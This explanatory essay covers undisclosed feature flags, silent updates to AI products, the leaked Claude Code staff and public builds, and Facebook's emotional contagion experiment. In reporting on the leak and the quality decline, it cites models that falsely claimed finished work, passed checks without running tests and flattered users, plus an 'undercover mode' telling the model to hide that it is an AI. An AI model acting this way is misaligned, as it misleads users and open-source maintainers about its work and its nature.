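# Undisclosed feature flags: the ethics and governance of changing software for some users without telling them

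## How feature flags give different users different software

A feature flag is a condition in software that turns a behaviour on or off for chosen users without a new release. Companies use flags to try a change on a few people before everyone gets it, to run experiments, to switch off a faulty function in an emergency, and to reserve functions for paying customers or their own staff. The same app can therefore behave differently for two people on the same day, often without either of them knowing. Many of these differences are minor, such as the colour of a button, but others affect how well the product works. In a product built on an AI model, a flag can alter the answers people rely on while the screen looks the same. How much a company should tell its users is an ethical and legal question, and the answer depends partly on what the flag hides, because some things are easier to disclose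 than others.

In code, a flag is a fork:

```
if flag_is_on("new_search", user):
    run the new search
else:
    run the old search
```

The program contains both versions of a feature, and a setting called a flag decides which one runs. Programmers also call flags toggles, switches, bits or flippers. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams, 2019) traces their use in frequent software releases to the photo site Flickr in 2009, though the if/else statement they rely on is far older. A flag's setting can depend on anything the company knows about the user. At Facebook, a system called Gatekeeper checks conditions such as country, device, number of friends, and whether the person works for the company. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) reports hundreds of such conditions, which engineers had combined into tens of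 thousands of flag projects.

### Flags fixed in the build and flags fetched from a server

A company sets some flags when it compiles the program, which turns the source code into an installable version called a build. Programmers were already doing this in the 1980s, according to the introduction to *Managing Feature Flags* (O'Reilly), mainly to support different processors and sometimes to keep experimental features out of the default build. Bun, a current toolkit for JavaScript programs, works the same way. It replaces each flag check with "true" or "false" and then deletes the branch that can no longer run. A company can compile the same source code twice, once with a flag on for its employees and once with it off for the public. The public build then lacks the feature's code, so a server can't activate it later and someone who takes the program apart won't find it.

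Other flags get their value while the program runs, usually from the company's server. This lets a company change an app that is already on someone's phone. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that does this for Facebook, Instagram and other Meta apps. The largest app had more than 4,300 groups of remote settings, which held over 26,000 individual values. On an average workday, Meta's developers changed more than 2,700 values in live use. A/B tests, which randomly assign users to versions of a product and compare the results, accounted for 41% of the values, and gradual releases for 26%.

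When a server sets a flag's value, both branches of the code may be on the user's device, where a determined outsider can find them, but the outsider cannot tell from the device which value the server sends to other people. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, warns companies that if a web address or browser cookie can override a flag, curious users may switch on unreleased features themselves.

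### Four purposes and a usual order

Hodgson, a software consultant, sorts flags by purpose and by how long they should last. A release flag hides unfinished work and should last a week or two. An experiment flag splits users into groups for an A/B test and lasts hours or weeks, until the company has enough data. An operations flag is an emergency switch. One online retailer he advised used such flags to turn off non-essential parts of its checkout just before a high-demand product launch. A permission flag gives certain people functions that others lack, such as premium features, and can last for years. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues add a fifth type, for developers' own testing.

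One flag can serve several of these roles over time. A shop might first use it to hide an unfinished panel of recommended products, then to test whether the panel raises sales, and finally to shut the panel off under heavy load. Temporary flags aren't always removed promptly, either. An earlier study cited by Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues found that 53% of release flags in Google's Chrome browser lasted for more than ten releases.

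A staged rollout releases a change to a growing share of users, often starting with the company's own staff. The code-hosting site GitHub calls this first stage "staff shipping" in *How we ship code faster and safer with feature flags* (2021). At first, only the employees building a feature can see it. When it is nearly ready, GitHub turns it on for all staff, publishes an internal notice and collects bug reports. For important changes, GitHub next enables the feature for a small group of outside users, whom it may interview. It then enables the feature for a percentage of users and raises that percentage. Tang and colleagues describe a sequence with more stages at Facebook, which began with the feature's own engineers, then moved to 1%, 10% and 100% of employees, then 5% of users in one region, and then 1%, 10% and 100% of users worldwide.

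The staff stage is a form of dogfooding, in which employees use their own company's product in daily work, partly to find its faults. Hodgson, who prefers the term "Champagne Brunch", stresses that the company picks the staff group deliberately but draws the groups for the later percentage stages at random. Faults can go unnoticed in the staff stage if employees don't run into them because they use the product differently or have newer devices.

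### Why engineers value flags

In a 2023 essay for the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, Charity Majors separates two acts that people often confuse: deploying, which puts new code on a company's machines, and releasing, which changes what users experience. Without flags, the two happen together, so a company that finds a mistake must rebuild and redeploy the program while customers keep using the faulty version. With a flag, the new code can sit unused for days until the company is ready to turn it on. GitHub reports that it can disable a flagged change in seconds, whereas reversing a deployment could take minutes and delay other teams.

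The case for flags is stronger in phone apps, because a company cannot force people to update them. Guo and colleagues found that one in ten installations of Meta's largest Android app was a version more than 217 days old. If one of those versions has a harmful bug behind a flag, Meta can switch the function off remotely. A flag also limits how many people encounter the bug. In an example from the same paper, a developer first releases a feature to 0.01% of users, which is 100,000 people for an app with a billion users.

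However, Meta's engineers found that small trials miss many bugs on phones because the bugs appear only on rare devices or in rarely used functions, so the company runs unusually large trials. Flags can also cause failures. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital mistakenly reused an old flag and reactivated code that had been unused for eight years. Its developers noticed within two minutes but needed 45 minutes to stop the system. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues put the loss at nearly $400 million, while Hodgson puts it at $460 million.

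None of these benefits depends on keeping flags secret from customers. A company could publish a list of its active flags and still turn any of them off in seconds. It must have other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting unannounced products or keeping an experiment's subjects from changing their behaviour.

### How a user lands in a group

When a company turns a flag on for 25% of users, it does not usually draw lots each time someone opens the app. That would make features appear and vanish. It uses a hash instead, a calculation that turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. An early version of Flipper, a flag library for the programming language Ruby, did the whole job in a line or two, which amounts to this:

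```
number = hash(flag_name + user_id) mod 100
flag is on if number < rollout_percentage
```

Suppose a user has the ID 48213 and a flag is named "new_search". The program joins the two into "new_search48213" and hashes the result. If the hash is 3,190,554,627, "mod 100" gives the remainder after division by 100, which is the last two digits, 27. The program compares 27 with the rollout percentage. At 25%, users with numbers from 0 to 24 get the new search, so this user keeps the old one. If the company raises the percentage to 30%, the user gets the new search and keeps it as the percentage rises to 100%.

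Commercial systems use the same basic method with refinements. The flag-software company LaunchDarkly sorts users into 100,000 buckets, compared with Flipper's 100, according to its *Percentage rollouts*, so a customer can release a change to as little as 0.001% of users. Because the assignment depends on the user's ID, someone with a work account and a private account may land in different groups. GitHub sometimes applies a flag to a whole organisation or code repository so that people who share data get the same version.

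Flipper's *Percentage of Actors* explains that the flag's name goes into the hash so that the same people do not get every feature first. Without the name, user 48213 would have one number for all flags. Anyone with a number from 0 to 4 would be in the first 5% for every change the company tried, good or bad, and most people would never be. With the name included, each user's number is calculated separately for each flag.

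When each flag selects its users independently, the flags together reach far more people than any one of them does alone. Suppose a company runs 20 such flags, each on for 5% of users. The chance that a given user has none of them, and so has the standard product, is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. The other 64% have at least one flag on, and about 26% of all users have two or more.

The number of possible versions doubles with each independent flag that splits users in half. One flag makes two versions, two make four, and ten make 1,024. With ten such flags, a service with a million users would have, on average, fewer than a thousand people on each version.

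Ronny Kohavi, who worked on experiments for Microsoft's search engine, wrote in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) that almost every user was in about 15 experiments at once, which allowed 30 billion possible combinations. Fifteen experiments with five versions each would produce that number. Kohavi concluded, "There is no single Bing any more." There were more possible combinations than people alive, so most had no user, and many users probably had one to themselves. However, two combinations might differ only in the layout of an advertisement.

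No company can test every version its flags can produce. GitHub runs its automated tests twice, once with all flags off by default and once with all of them on. Hodgson considers a few configurations enough, because most flags do not affect one another. That is usually right, but the exceptions are hard to find. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes one in the company's coding assistant. A bug made the assistant discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. It also decided that more of its staff should use the exact public build.

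### What a flag can change in an AI product

The model is only one part of an AI product. The provider's servers assemble the parts for each request, and a feature flag can switch any of them.

| Part | What it does | What a user might notice after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the answers | Different knowledge, style or mistakes |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's own message | Shorter answers, a new tone |
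| Reasoning effort | Sets how much the model works through a problem before it answers | Faster replies, weaker work on hard tasks |
| Tools | Let the model search the web, run code or open files | Abilities that appear or go missing |
| Classifiers | Sort requests, for instance to flag those that a safety rule covers | A refusal or warning where there was none |
| Routing | Chooses automatically which model answers a request | Uneven quality from one question to the next |

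*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of providers' disclosure practices, defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed AI system behaves and that the provider does not publicly disclose. It groups these changes into layers. The first is the model itself, where changes include further training and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. The second is the surrounding system, which includes prompts, classifiers, tools, routing and the computing budget for each answer. The third covers differences between a chatbot and the API, the interface through which other companies' programs use the same model.

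The product name can stay the same through these changes because it refers to whatever combination the provider currently serves. Many model names are aliases, which the provider can point to a different version. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" in its API for several successive models since May 2024. Some providers also offer snapshots, which are names that each refer to one fixed version. A snapshot's model stays the same, but the provider can still change the routing or a classifier around it without changing the name.

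On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users saw the name GPT-4o throughout. The blogger Willison (2025) noted that the model had gone through five major updates since its launch.

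Between March 4 and April 16, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and added a system prompt instruction that capped most final answers at 100 words. The model names did not change, and developers who used the same models through the API were not affected. Users therefore could not predict a model's behaviour even from its exact name.

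### Three things a company may leave undisclosed

A company can choose not to disclose that a flag exists, which group a user is in, or what the flag does.

GitHub's staff shipping, in which the company enables a new feature for its employees, hides the feature's existence from the public. If the feature would be visible in an employee's public repositories, GitHub enables it only in private ones. Employees learn from an internal notice that the feature exists and that they have it.

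A company can announce a change without telling users whether they have it. In July 2026 OpenAI told users that it was releasing the model GPT-5.6 Sol to paying customers and that availability "may vary during rollout". The uncertainty did little harm, because customers could check the menu to see whether they had the model. Lower reasoning effort or a stricter classifier would not appear in a menu, so a customer who read that "some users" had such a change would have no direct way to tell whether it caused a poor answer.

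"What a flag does" can mean either the change the company made or the effects of that change. The company knows the change and could describe it on the first day, but it often does not know the effects and runs an experiment to find out. Kohavi reports that fewer than a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measures they were meant to improve. Anthropic tested its word limit for several weeks and found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction. Companies can therefore meet a duty to disclose changes in advance, but a duty to disclose effects would partly require them to report back later.

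Companies that use feature flags usually have the records they would need to tell users about them. In a survey of practitioners at 38 companies by Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues, every respondent used a dedicated tool to manage flags, and many logged each change. GitHub's tool shows who altered a flag and when. Hodgson advises that every system with flags should let its operators look up the current settings. He does not extend the advice to users, but they would need much the same information.

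### Change over time and difference between users

A product can change for everyone on a certain date, or it can differ between two people at the same moment. Users experience both as "it behaves differently". One person can establish a change over time by repeating the same task on two dates, but to establish a difference between users, two people must try the same task at the same time. A person who joins a service midway through a long experiment and stays in one group will never see a change, even if she keeps careful records of her old results.

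A staged rollout combines differences between users with changes over time. Suppose a company raises a flag from 5% to 100% over four weeks. A user with the number 3 gets the change in the first week, and a user with the number 97 gets it in the last. Between those weeks, the first user may complain that the product has become worse, while the second truthfully replies that nothing has changed. Once the flag reaches 100%, both have the same software, and only old records can show that they once differed. Anthropic's three changes caused a similar confusion. The first two were in force together from March 26 to April 7, and the third came on April 16, after the company had dealt with both. Each affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", and together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, which the company at first struggled to distinguish from the usual complaints.

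Some flags are on for a percentage of requests rather than users, so the same person can get the new code on one click and the old code on the next. GitHub calls this dark shipping and reserves it for internal changes that users are not supposed to notice. An AI provider that routes requests among models can similarly give one user answers from different models. Since a model's answers usually vary somewhat even when nothing has changed, a single odd reply is weak evidence of a second version, and an outsider must repeat the same request many times to distinguish a second version from chance variation.

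## Versions reserved for a company's own staff

Companies that release changes in stages usually start with their own employees, and customers seldom learn what the employees' version contains. An accident at Anthropic revealed one such version on March 31, 2026, when developers found that a routine update of Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, included a debugging file that led to the program's full source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* credits the discovery to Chaofan Shou, whom *Inside Claude Code* describes as an intern at a blockchain startup. Within hours, developers had copied the roughly 1,900 source files across GitHub.

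Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that it had exposed no customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the company denied bypassing its normal release safeguards, and that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. Anthropic did not discuss in these statements how its employees' version differed from its customers'.

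### How Anthropic built two versions

Anthropic compiled Claude Code separately for employees and for the public. Throughout the source, its programmers had wrapped staff-only material in a check like this:

```
if (process.env.USER_TYPE === 'ant') {
    add the staff-only instruction or tool
}
```

"Ant" stands for an Anthropic employee. For the public build, the compiler replaced `process.env.USER_TYPE` with the word "external". Since "external" never equals "ant", the compiler deleted everything inside the braces. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, a chapter of an online guide to the source, explains that programmers had to write the check out in full each time. If they had stored its result under a shorter name, the compiler would not have detected that the code could never run, and would have left the staff-only text in the public program. The leaked files came from the stage before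 the compiler deletes anything, so they held both versions.

Other flags got their values from Anthropic's servers while the program ran. Their names begin with "tengu", the project's codename, and some continue with unrelated words, as in "tengu_frond_boric", so an outsider cannot infer their purpose from the name. One of these flags gave employees a list of models reserved for them. It could also set their default model and reasoning effort and add text to the end of their system prompt, so Anthropic could change the staff version without compiling a new one. Employees, but not customers, could override flag values on their own machines.

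The leaked files show what the employees' build could do, but not what any employee's copy did on a given day, because they do not include the values that the servers sent. The evidence about customers is firmer, because code that the compiler had deleted could not run on their machines.

Analysts who counted the flags got different totals because they counted different things. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* found at least 291 checks for employees in 143 files, 89 flags that the compiler resolves, and more than 500 server flags. Adding these numbers does not give a count of hidden features, because one feature may need many checks and some server flags only control things like how often the program records events. Axios reported "dozens" of flags for capabilities that looked finished but had not shipped, which is a much narrower category. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain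 Sight* also estimates that customers could not see 30 to 40% of the program's functions, but gives no method.

### What employees had and customers lacked

The file that assembles the system prompt shows the differences most clearly. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing* lists nine staff-only entries in this file and calls the list complete, but CodeDocs Vault's *Prompts and Guardrails (verbatim)* reproduces at least two more. The main differences were these:

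| Subject | Employees' instructions | Customers' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting results | Report failed tests and skipped checks, and never present unfinished work as done | No equivalent |
| Checking work | Run the test or script before calling a task complete, or admit that this was impossible | No equivalent |
| Disagreeing | Point out the user's misconceptions and any bugs near the requested change | No equivalent |
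| Comments in code | Write none by default, and keep existing ones unless they are wrong or their code is gone | Add them only where the logic is unclear |
| Writing to the user | Make sure the reader can follow without asking again, in at most 25 words between actions and 100 at the end | Go straight to the point and be extra concise |
| Using Git, which records versions of code | A short pointer to ready-made commands | A long list of rules against destructive commands |

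Customers therefore had some guidance that employees lacked, and the last row may reflect a difference in tools more than in quality. The first three rows are harder to explain that way. Suppose an employee and a customer each ask for a repair to a login page, and two of forty tests fail afterwards. Anthropic had explicitly instructed the employee's copy to report such failures. The customer's copy had no such instruction, though it might well have reported them anyway.

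Employees also had a second model that checked the first one's work. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026) describes this "verification agent", which was mandatory for larger tasks, such as those that changed three or more files. Anthropic instructed it to try to break the new code rather than confirm that it worked. It could run commands but not edit the project. It had to show the exact command and output for each check, and the main model could not overrule a failing verdict. Its instructions warned against two habits that Anthropic had documented: writing "PASS" after reading code without running anything, and accepting work because the easy first 80% looked good.

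### The false-claims figures

An Anthropic programmer left a comment beside the instruction on reporting results: "False-claims mitigation for Capybara v8 (29-30% FC rate vs v4's 16.7%)". Version 8 of a model codenamed Capybara had made false claims about 1.75 times as often as version 4, and the instruction was meant to reduce them. It also prohibited the opposite fault of burying confirmed results in disclaimers or calling finished work "partial". The neighbouring instruction, to run a test before declaring success, addressed what a programmer had labelled a lack of thoroughness in the same model.

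The comment does not define a false claim or describe the tests. *Inside Claude Code* takes it to mean that the model makes false or exaggerated claims around 30% of the time. That interpretation may be too broad, because Anthropic could have measured the rate on tasks it chose because they tend to make models overstate their success.

It is also uncertain whether customers were using this model. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing* places Capybara among the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models, which customers had. But Nolan reports that a draft Anthropic blog post obtained by Fortune used Capybara as the internal name of a forthcoming model, larger than any the company then sold. Other parts of the source code fit Fortune's account better. They give Opus 4.6 the codename Fennec, according to *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source*, and they list Capybara among the names that employees'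 copies must never reveal in public.

If Capybara was unreleased, employees had both the less truthful model and the instruction meant to correct it, while customers had neither. That would greatly weaken the accusation that Anthropic kept a known remedy from people who needed it. The accusation would still have some basis, because even the earlier version had a false-claim rate of 16.7%, according to the comment, and an instruction to report failures honestly might have helped with other models too.

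### Undercover mode

Anthropic's employees also use Claude Code to contribute to other people's open-source projects, and the company built an "undercover mode" for this work. *source dump of claude code*, a copy of the leaked files, includes the 89 lines that define it. The mode comes on automatically unless the program recognises the project as one of Anthropic's internal ones. Employees can force it on but not off, and a notice explains it the first time it comes on automatically.

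In this mode, Anthropic tells the model that it is "operating UNDERCOVER" and must not blow its cover. The rules apply to commit messages, the short notes that describe changes to code, and to pull requests, which ask a project to accept the changes. The model must leave out internal codenames, unreleased version numbers and the names of internal projects and chat channels. It must also leave out the phrase "Claude Code", "any mention that you are an AI", and any line that credits it as a co-author. Anthropic tells it to write "as a human developer would" and gives "Generated with Claude Code" as an example of what never to write.

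The programmers write in the file's opening comment that the mode is meant to prevent leaks of codenames and other internal information. It even keeps the names of public models out of the system prompt, because such a name might later refer to a model that Anthropic has not announced. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that the company may have wanted to test advanced models, or work with unannounced partners, without revealing either.

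Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, accepted part of this reasoning. In Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, he calls it reasonable to hide codenames but adds, "Having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing." Disclosure matters to open-source maintainers because they decide whether to accept code from strangers, and some would check a change more closely, or differently, if they knew a model had written it. Others reply that people are responsible for the code they submit, whatever tool they used, and that Claude Code also lets customers remove the co-author line. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

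Protecting codenames explains most of the rules but not all of them. Claude Code is a public product, so a line such as "written with AI assistance" would reveal no secret. However, the rules cover only commit messages and pull requests, and Anthropic did not instruct the model to deny being an AI if a maintainer asked. Only employees had the mode, because the compiler reduced it to code that does nothing in the public build, though some press accounts, including Scientific American's, can give the impression that every user's copy behaved this way. The source does not show how many public contributions employees made with it.

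### Early testing or a better product

*What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* concludes that professional customers get a version that Anthropic has made "less strict". On this view, Anthropic knew how to make its product more dependable and kept the better version for itself. The paper advises these customers to copy the honest-reporting and verification rules into their own project instructions. Those rules are short and seem useful to anyone who relies on the program's reports.

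The programmers' comments support a different explanation. Beside the instructions to verify work and to point out misconceptions, they wrote "un-gate once validated on external via A/B", meaning that they planned to remove the staff-only restriction after an A/B test on customers. Beside the word limits they wrote "Ant-only to measure quality impact first". Ralabs' *What Anthropic accidentally taught us about building with AI* infers that Anthropic tries more ambitious prompts on its employees and gives customers those the data support. An instruction that sounds sensible can still make a model worse, which is a good reason to try it on a small group.

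The comments are good evidence of what the programmers intended, but they do not show how long employees kept an advantage. The comment on honest reporting includes no plan to extend the instruction to customers. The leak also captured the source code at a single moment, so a reader cannot tell whether a trial had been running for a week or a year.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic says that employees had used "auto mode" since January. This feature lets a classifier approve or block the model's actions instead of the user. Customers first got it on March 24, two to three months later. Wu also says that new features go first to employees and a few early customers, and that the company releases only those that reach a set level of use and retention. Employees therefore have some features that customers will never get,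 including ones that employees soon abandon.

Both explanations can be true of the same instruction. Whatever the company's motive, employees have a better product during a trial that succeeds and a worse one during a trial that fails. Of the staff-only instructions, only the word limits have a well-documented later history, and they made the product worse.

### The decline of March and April 2026

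By the time of the leak, customers had been complaining for weeks that Claude Code's work had gotten worse. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chip maker AMD, posted an analysis on the program's GitHub page. The post drew more than 2,200 reactions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The analysis covered 6,852 sessions, with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a command.

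According to Claw Times, which relayed a report in The Register, the average number of times the model read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. Claw Times also reports that Laurenzo's team ran a script to detect when the model stopped too early, asked for needless permission or denied responsibility for a fault. The script found no cases before March 8, then an average of ten a day through the end of the month.

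Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on April 6 in the Hacker News discussion *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. He named two changes that could have reduced the model's reasoning. Since February 9, the model had set the length of its own reasoning, and in early March the company had lowered the default effort to medium. He added that a third change, in February, had hidden the reasoning without shortening it, so someone analyzing saved sessions could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. Cherny defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users. The next day, Anthropic restored the higher default.

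On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem, an account of what had gone wrong, which traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In force in 2026 | Notice to users described in the postmortem | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | A message in the program explained it | Less delay, but users found the program less intelligent |
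| Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | None | A bug kept clearing it, and the model became forgetful and repetitive |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | None | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Before the first change, Anthropic's own tests had shown that medium reasoning effort gave slightly less intelligent results. It accepted the loss because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The message in the program did not reach everyone, and one user wrote in the Hacker News discussion that he had not known about the new default until the quality of the output "nosedived". Anthropic then made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium.

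**The reasoning bug.** Anthropic stores a temporary copy of each conversation to make the next request cheaper and faster. The copy expires after a period without activity, so Anthropic decided to drop old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour, which it would have to reprocess anyway. The program should have done this once, when the user returned, but it discarded earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic believes the extra processing also explains why some customers reached their usage limits early. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic called these stale sessions a "corner case", but Willison had 11 idle sessions open when he read the postmortem and estimated that he spent more time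 prompting in such sessions than in recent ones.

**The word limits.** Customers received almost the same text as the leak had shown in the employees' build. The only difference was in the exception for complex tasks, where "non-trivial detail" became "more detail". In the leaked comment, a programmer estimated that numerical limits would cut the model's output by about 1.2% compared with asking it to be concise. Anthropic released the limits with a new model, Opus 4.7, after its internal tests showed no harm. It removed lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations, only when it investigated the complaints. One evaluation showed the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits.

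Anthropic blames its narrow first evaluations. The leaked prompt suggests another possible cause, which the company has not proposed. Employees tried the limits alongside instructions to verify work, report failures and explain results clearly. Customers had none of those instructions at the end of March. Anthropic did say that the limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". A trial among employees may not predict how an instruction will affect customers whose other instructions are different.

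InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a user who reported that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. This is weak evidence that Anthropic left them in, because customers' prompts had already contained a request to "be extra concise" in March, and the words the user quoted resemble that request more than the later numerical limits.

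### How much the postmortem explains

InfoQ finds that the symptoms in Laurenzo's analysis closely match Anthropic's three causes, although the postmortem does not confirm all her claims. A model that reasons less, or loses its earlier reasoning, could well start editing before it has read enough. But the dates only partly match, because the analysis dated a 67% fall in reasoning depth to late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny's point about hidden reasoning could explain that figure, but not the fall in how often the model read code, a count that does not depend on visible reasoning.

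A Hacker News user who claimed to have written the report said they had set effort to the maximum and turned off the mode in which the model decides how long to reason, so the lower default should not have applied. The same person accused Anthropic of secretly cutting the reasoning available to subscribers to about a tenth. Nothing in the postmortem supports this, and Anthropic maintains that it never intentionally degrades its models. But the bug began on March 26, so the deterioration the team recorded earlier that month has no confirmed cause. The team's logs all came from one kind of demanding work, and other customers in the same discussion had noticed no decline.

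Many customers were angrier about the delay than about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's executives at first attributed the problems to changes meant to reduce response time and token use, and said the company had announced those changes in its public changelog. Some users felt that the company had blamed them for its own mistakes. Others suspected that it was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure but denied that it had lacked transparency, and pointed to the postmortem. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the aim was to save computing power, because lower effort reduces both response time and computing use.

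### Dogfooding on a different build

Dogfooding reveals a fault only if employees use a version that contains it. Anthropic wrote that its internal use and evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. InfoQ lists the employees' different builds among the reasons Anthropic missed all three problems, but this explains only the reasoning bug well. Anthropic already knew about the drawback of lower effort and had accepted it, and employees had tried the word limits themselves.

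The separate build only partly explains why engineers missed the bug. Two experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and only the one with message queues was confined to the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, and because of it engineers missed the bug "even when testing external builds". Many employees would still not have seen the bug if they had all used the public version.

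Anthropic nevertheless promised that "a larger share of internal staff" would use the exact public build. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to use longer trials and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. It opened an account on X to explain product decisions. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked it to "at least tell users when the system prompt has changed," but Anthropic did not promise to announce each change.

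It is not publicly known whether Anthropic kept its promise about the public build. The company gave no figure or deadline that outsiders could check. In Willison's interview, published in July 2026, the team confirmed that employees still received features first but did not say how many of them worked on the public build. Giving employees features first would be compatible with the promise if more of them than before used the public build for their ordinary work.

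One exchange in the interview suggests that even the people who made the two builds had trouble telling them apart. Willison asked whether Claude Code was running yet on a rewritten version of Bun, its underlying toolkit. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic answered, "Internally we have." Willison later found that customers had apparently been running the new version since June 17.

The interview also shows that the leaked prompt is a limited guide to the current product. By then, Anthropic had cut the system prompt by 80% for its newest models and was writing a different prompt for each model. Wu said the team had softened some instructions telling the model to verify its work because they did not suit every small change. Willison asked the company to publish Claude Code's prompts, as it already does for its chatbot, and Wu said she would note the request. Unless the prompts are published, customers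 cannot easily learn whether the staff-only instructions on honest reporting were ever added to their version.

### Staff versions at other companies

GitHub and Facebook also give employees a different version first. In their accounts of staged rollouts, the companies explain how a feature reaches the public, but not whether employees keep any features or settings permanently.

For AI products, it matters more whether employees get different instructions, models or reasoning effort under the same product name. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's two prompts only because the company published its source by mistake. They have had no similar view of the versions that OpenAI and Google employees use, so they cannot tell from the leak whether Anthropic's practice is unusual.

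## Experiments on users who are not told

Unlike most employees who try an unfinished version, customers in an A/B test usually don't know that they are part of a test. Most of these tests attract no attention even when they become known. The ones that caused public anger changed something that users cared about or were paying for.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook kept 689,003 users from seeing some of their friends' emotional posts, to test whether people pick up emotions from what they read online. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results more than two years later in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University during the study.

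Facebook's News Feed already left out many posts, because people's friends write more than anyone can read. The experiment added another filter. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. In one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, set by the user's ID number, of being left out whenever the user loaded the feed. A second group lost negative posts in the same way. Hidden posts stayed on the friends' own pages and could appear in the feed at another time.

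Each group needed its own control group, because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one. A user who lost a tenth of all positive posts lost 4.68% of the whole feed, about twice as much as a user who lost a tenth of the negative ones. Facebook removed matching shares of posts from the control groups' feeds without regard to emotion. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. The table shows how each group differed from its control, in percentage points of all words written.

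| Posts that Facebook hid | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

The largest of these changes was one fewer positive word per thousand. Researchers often express an effect as a fraction of the normal variation between people, and by convention they call 0.2 small. The largest effect here was 0.02 and the smallest 0.001. Facebook could detect such differences only because each group had about 155,000 people who posted during the week.

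The study also measured people's words rather than their moods. A post that says "not happy" contains a positive word, and people may echo the vocabulary around them. Kramer and colleagues replied that echoing could not be the whole explanation, since people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. Their point is fair, but it relies on the two weakest results in the table. People whose feeds had lost positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words altogether, a more straightforward finding that got less attention.

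Kramer and colleagues argued that tiny effects still matter at Facebook's size, because even the smallest effect they found would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. Their argument also makes it harder to defend the experiment by saying its effects were too small to concern anyone.

According to the paper, users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Many readers disagreed, and the journal responded within weeks. Verma (2014), in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, explained that Cornell's ethics board had not overseen the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal expects its authors to follow the federal rules on human subjects, but Facebook, as a private company, did not have to. Verma, the editor-in-chief, stood by the decision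 to publish but called it a matter of concern that Facebook's methods may not have been "fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

In October 2014, Facebook's chief technology officer announced new rules for research in *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014). He wrote that the company had been "unprepared" for the reaction and should have considered methods other than an experiment. Under the new rules, studies of particular groups or of deeply personal subjects such as emotions, and studies with academic partners, would need a stricter review by a panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff. Facebook also added research practices to the training of new engineers and put its published studies on one website.

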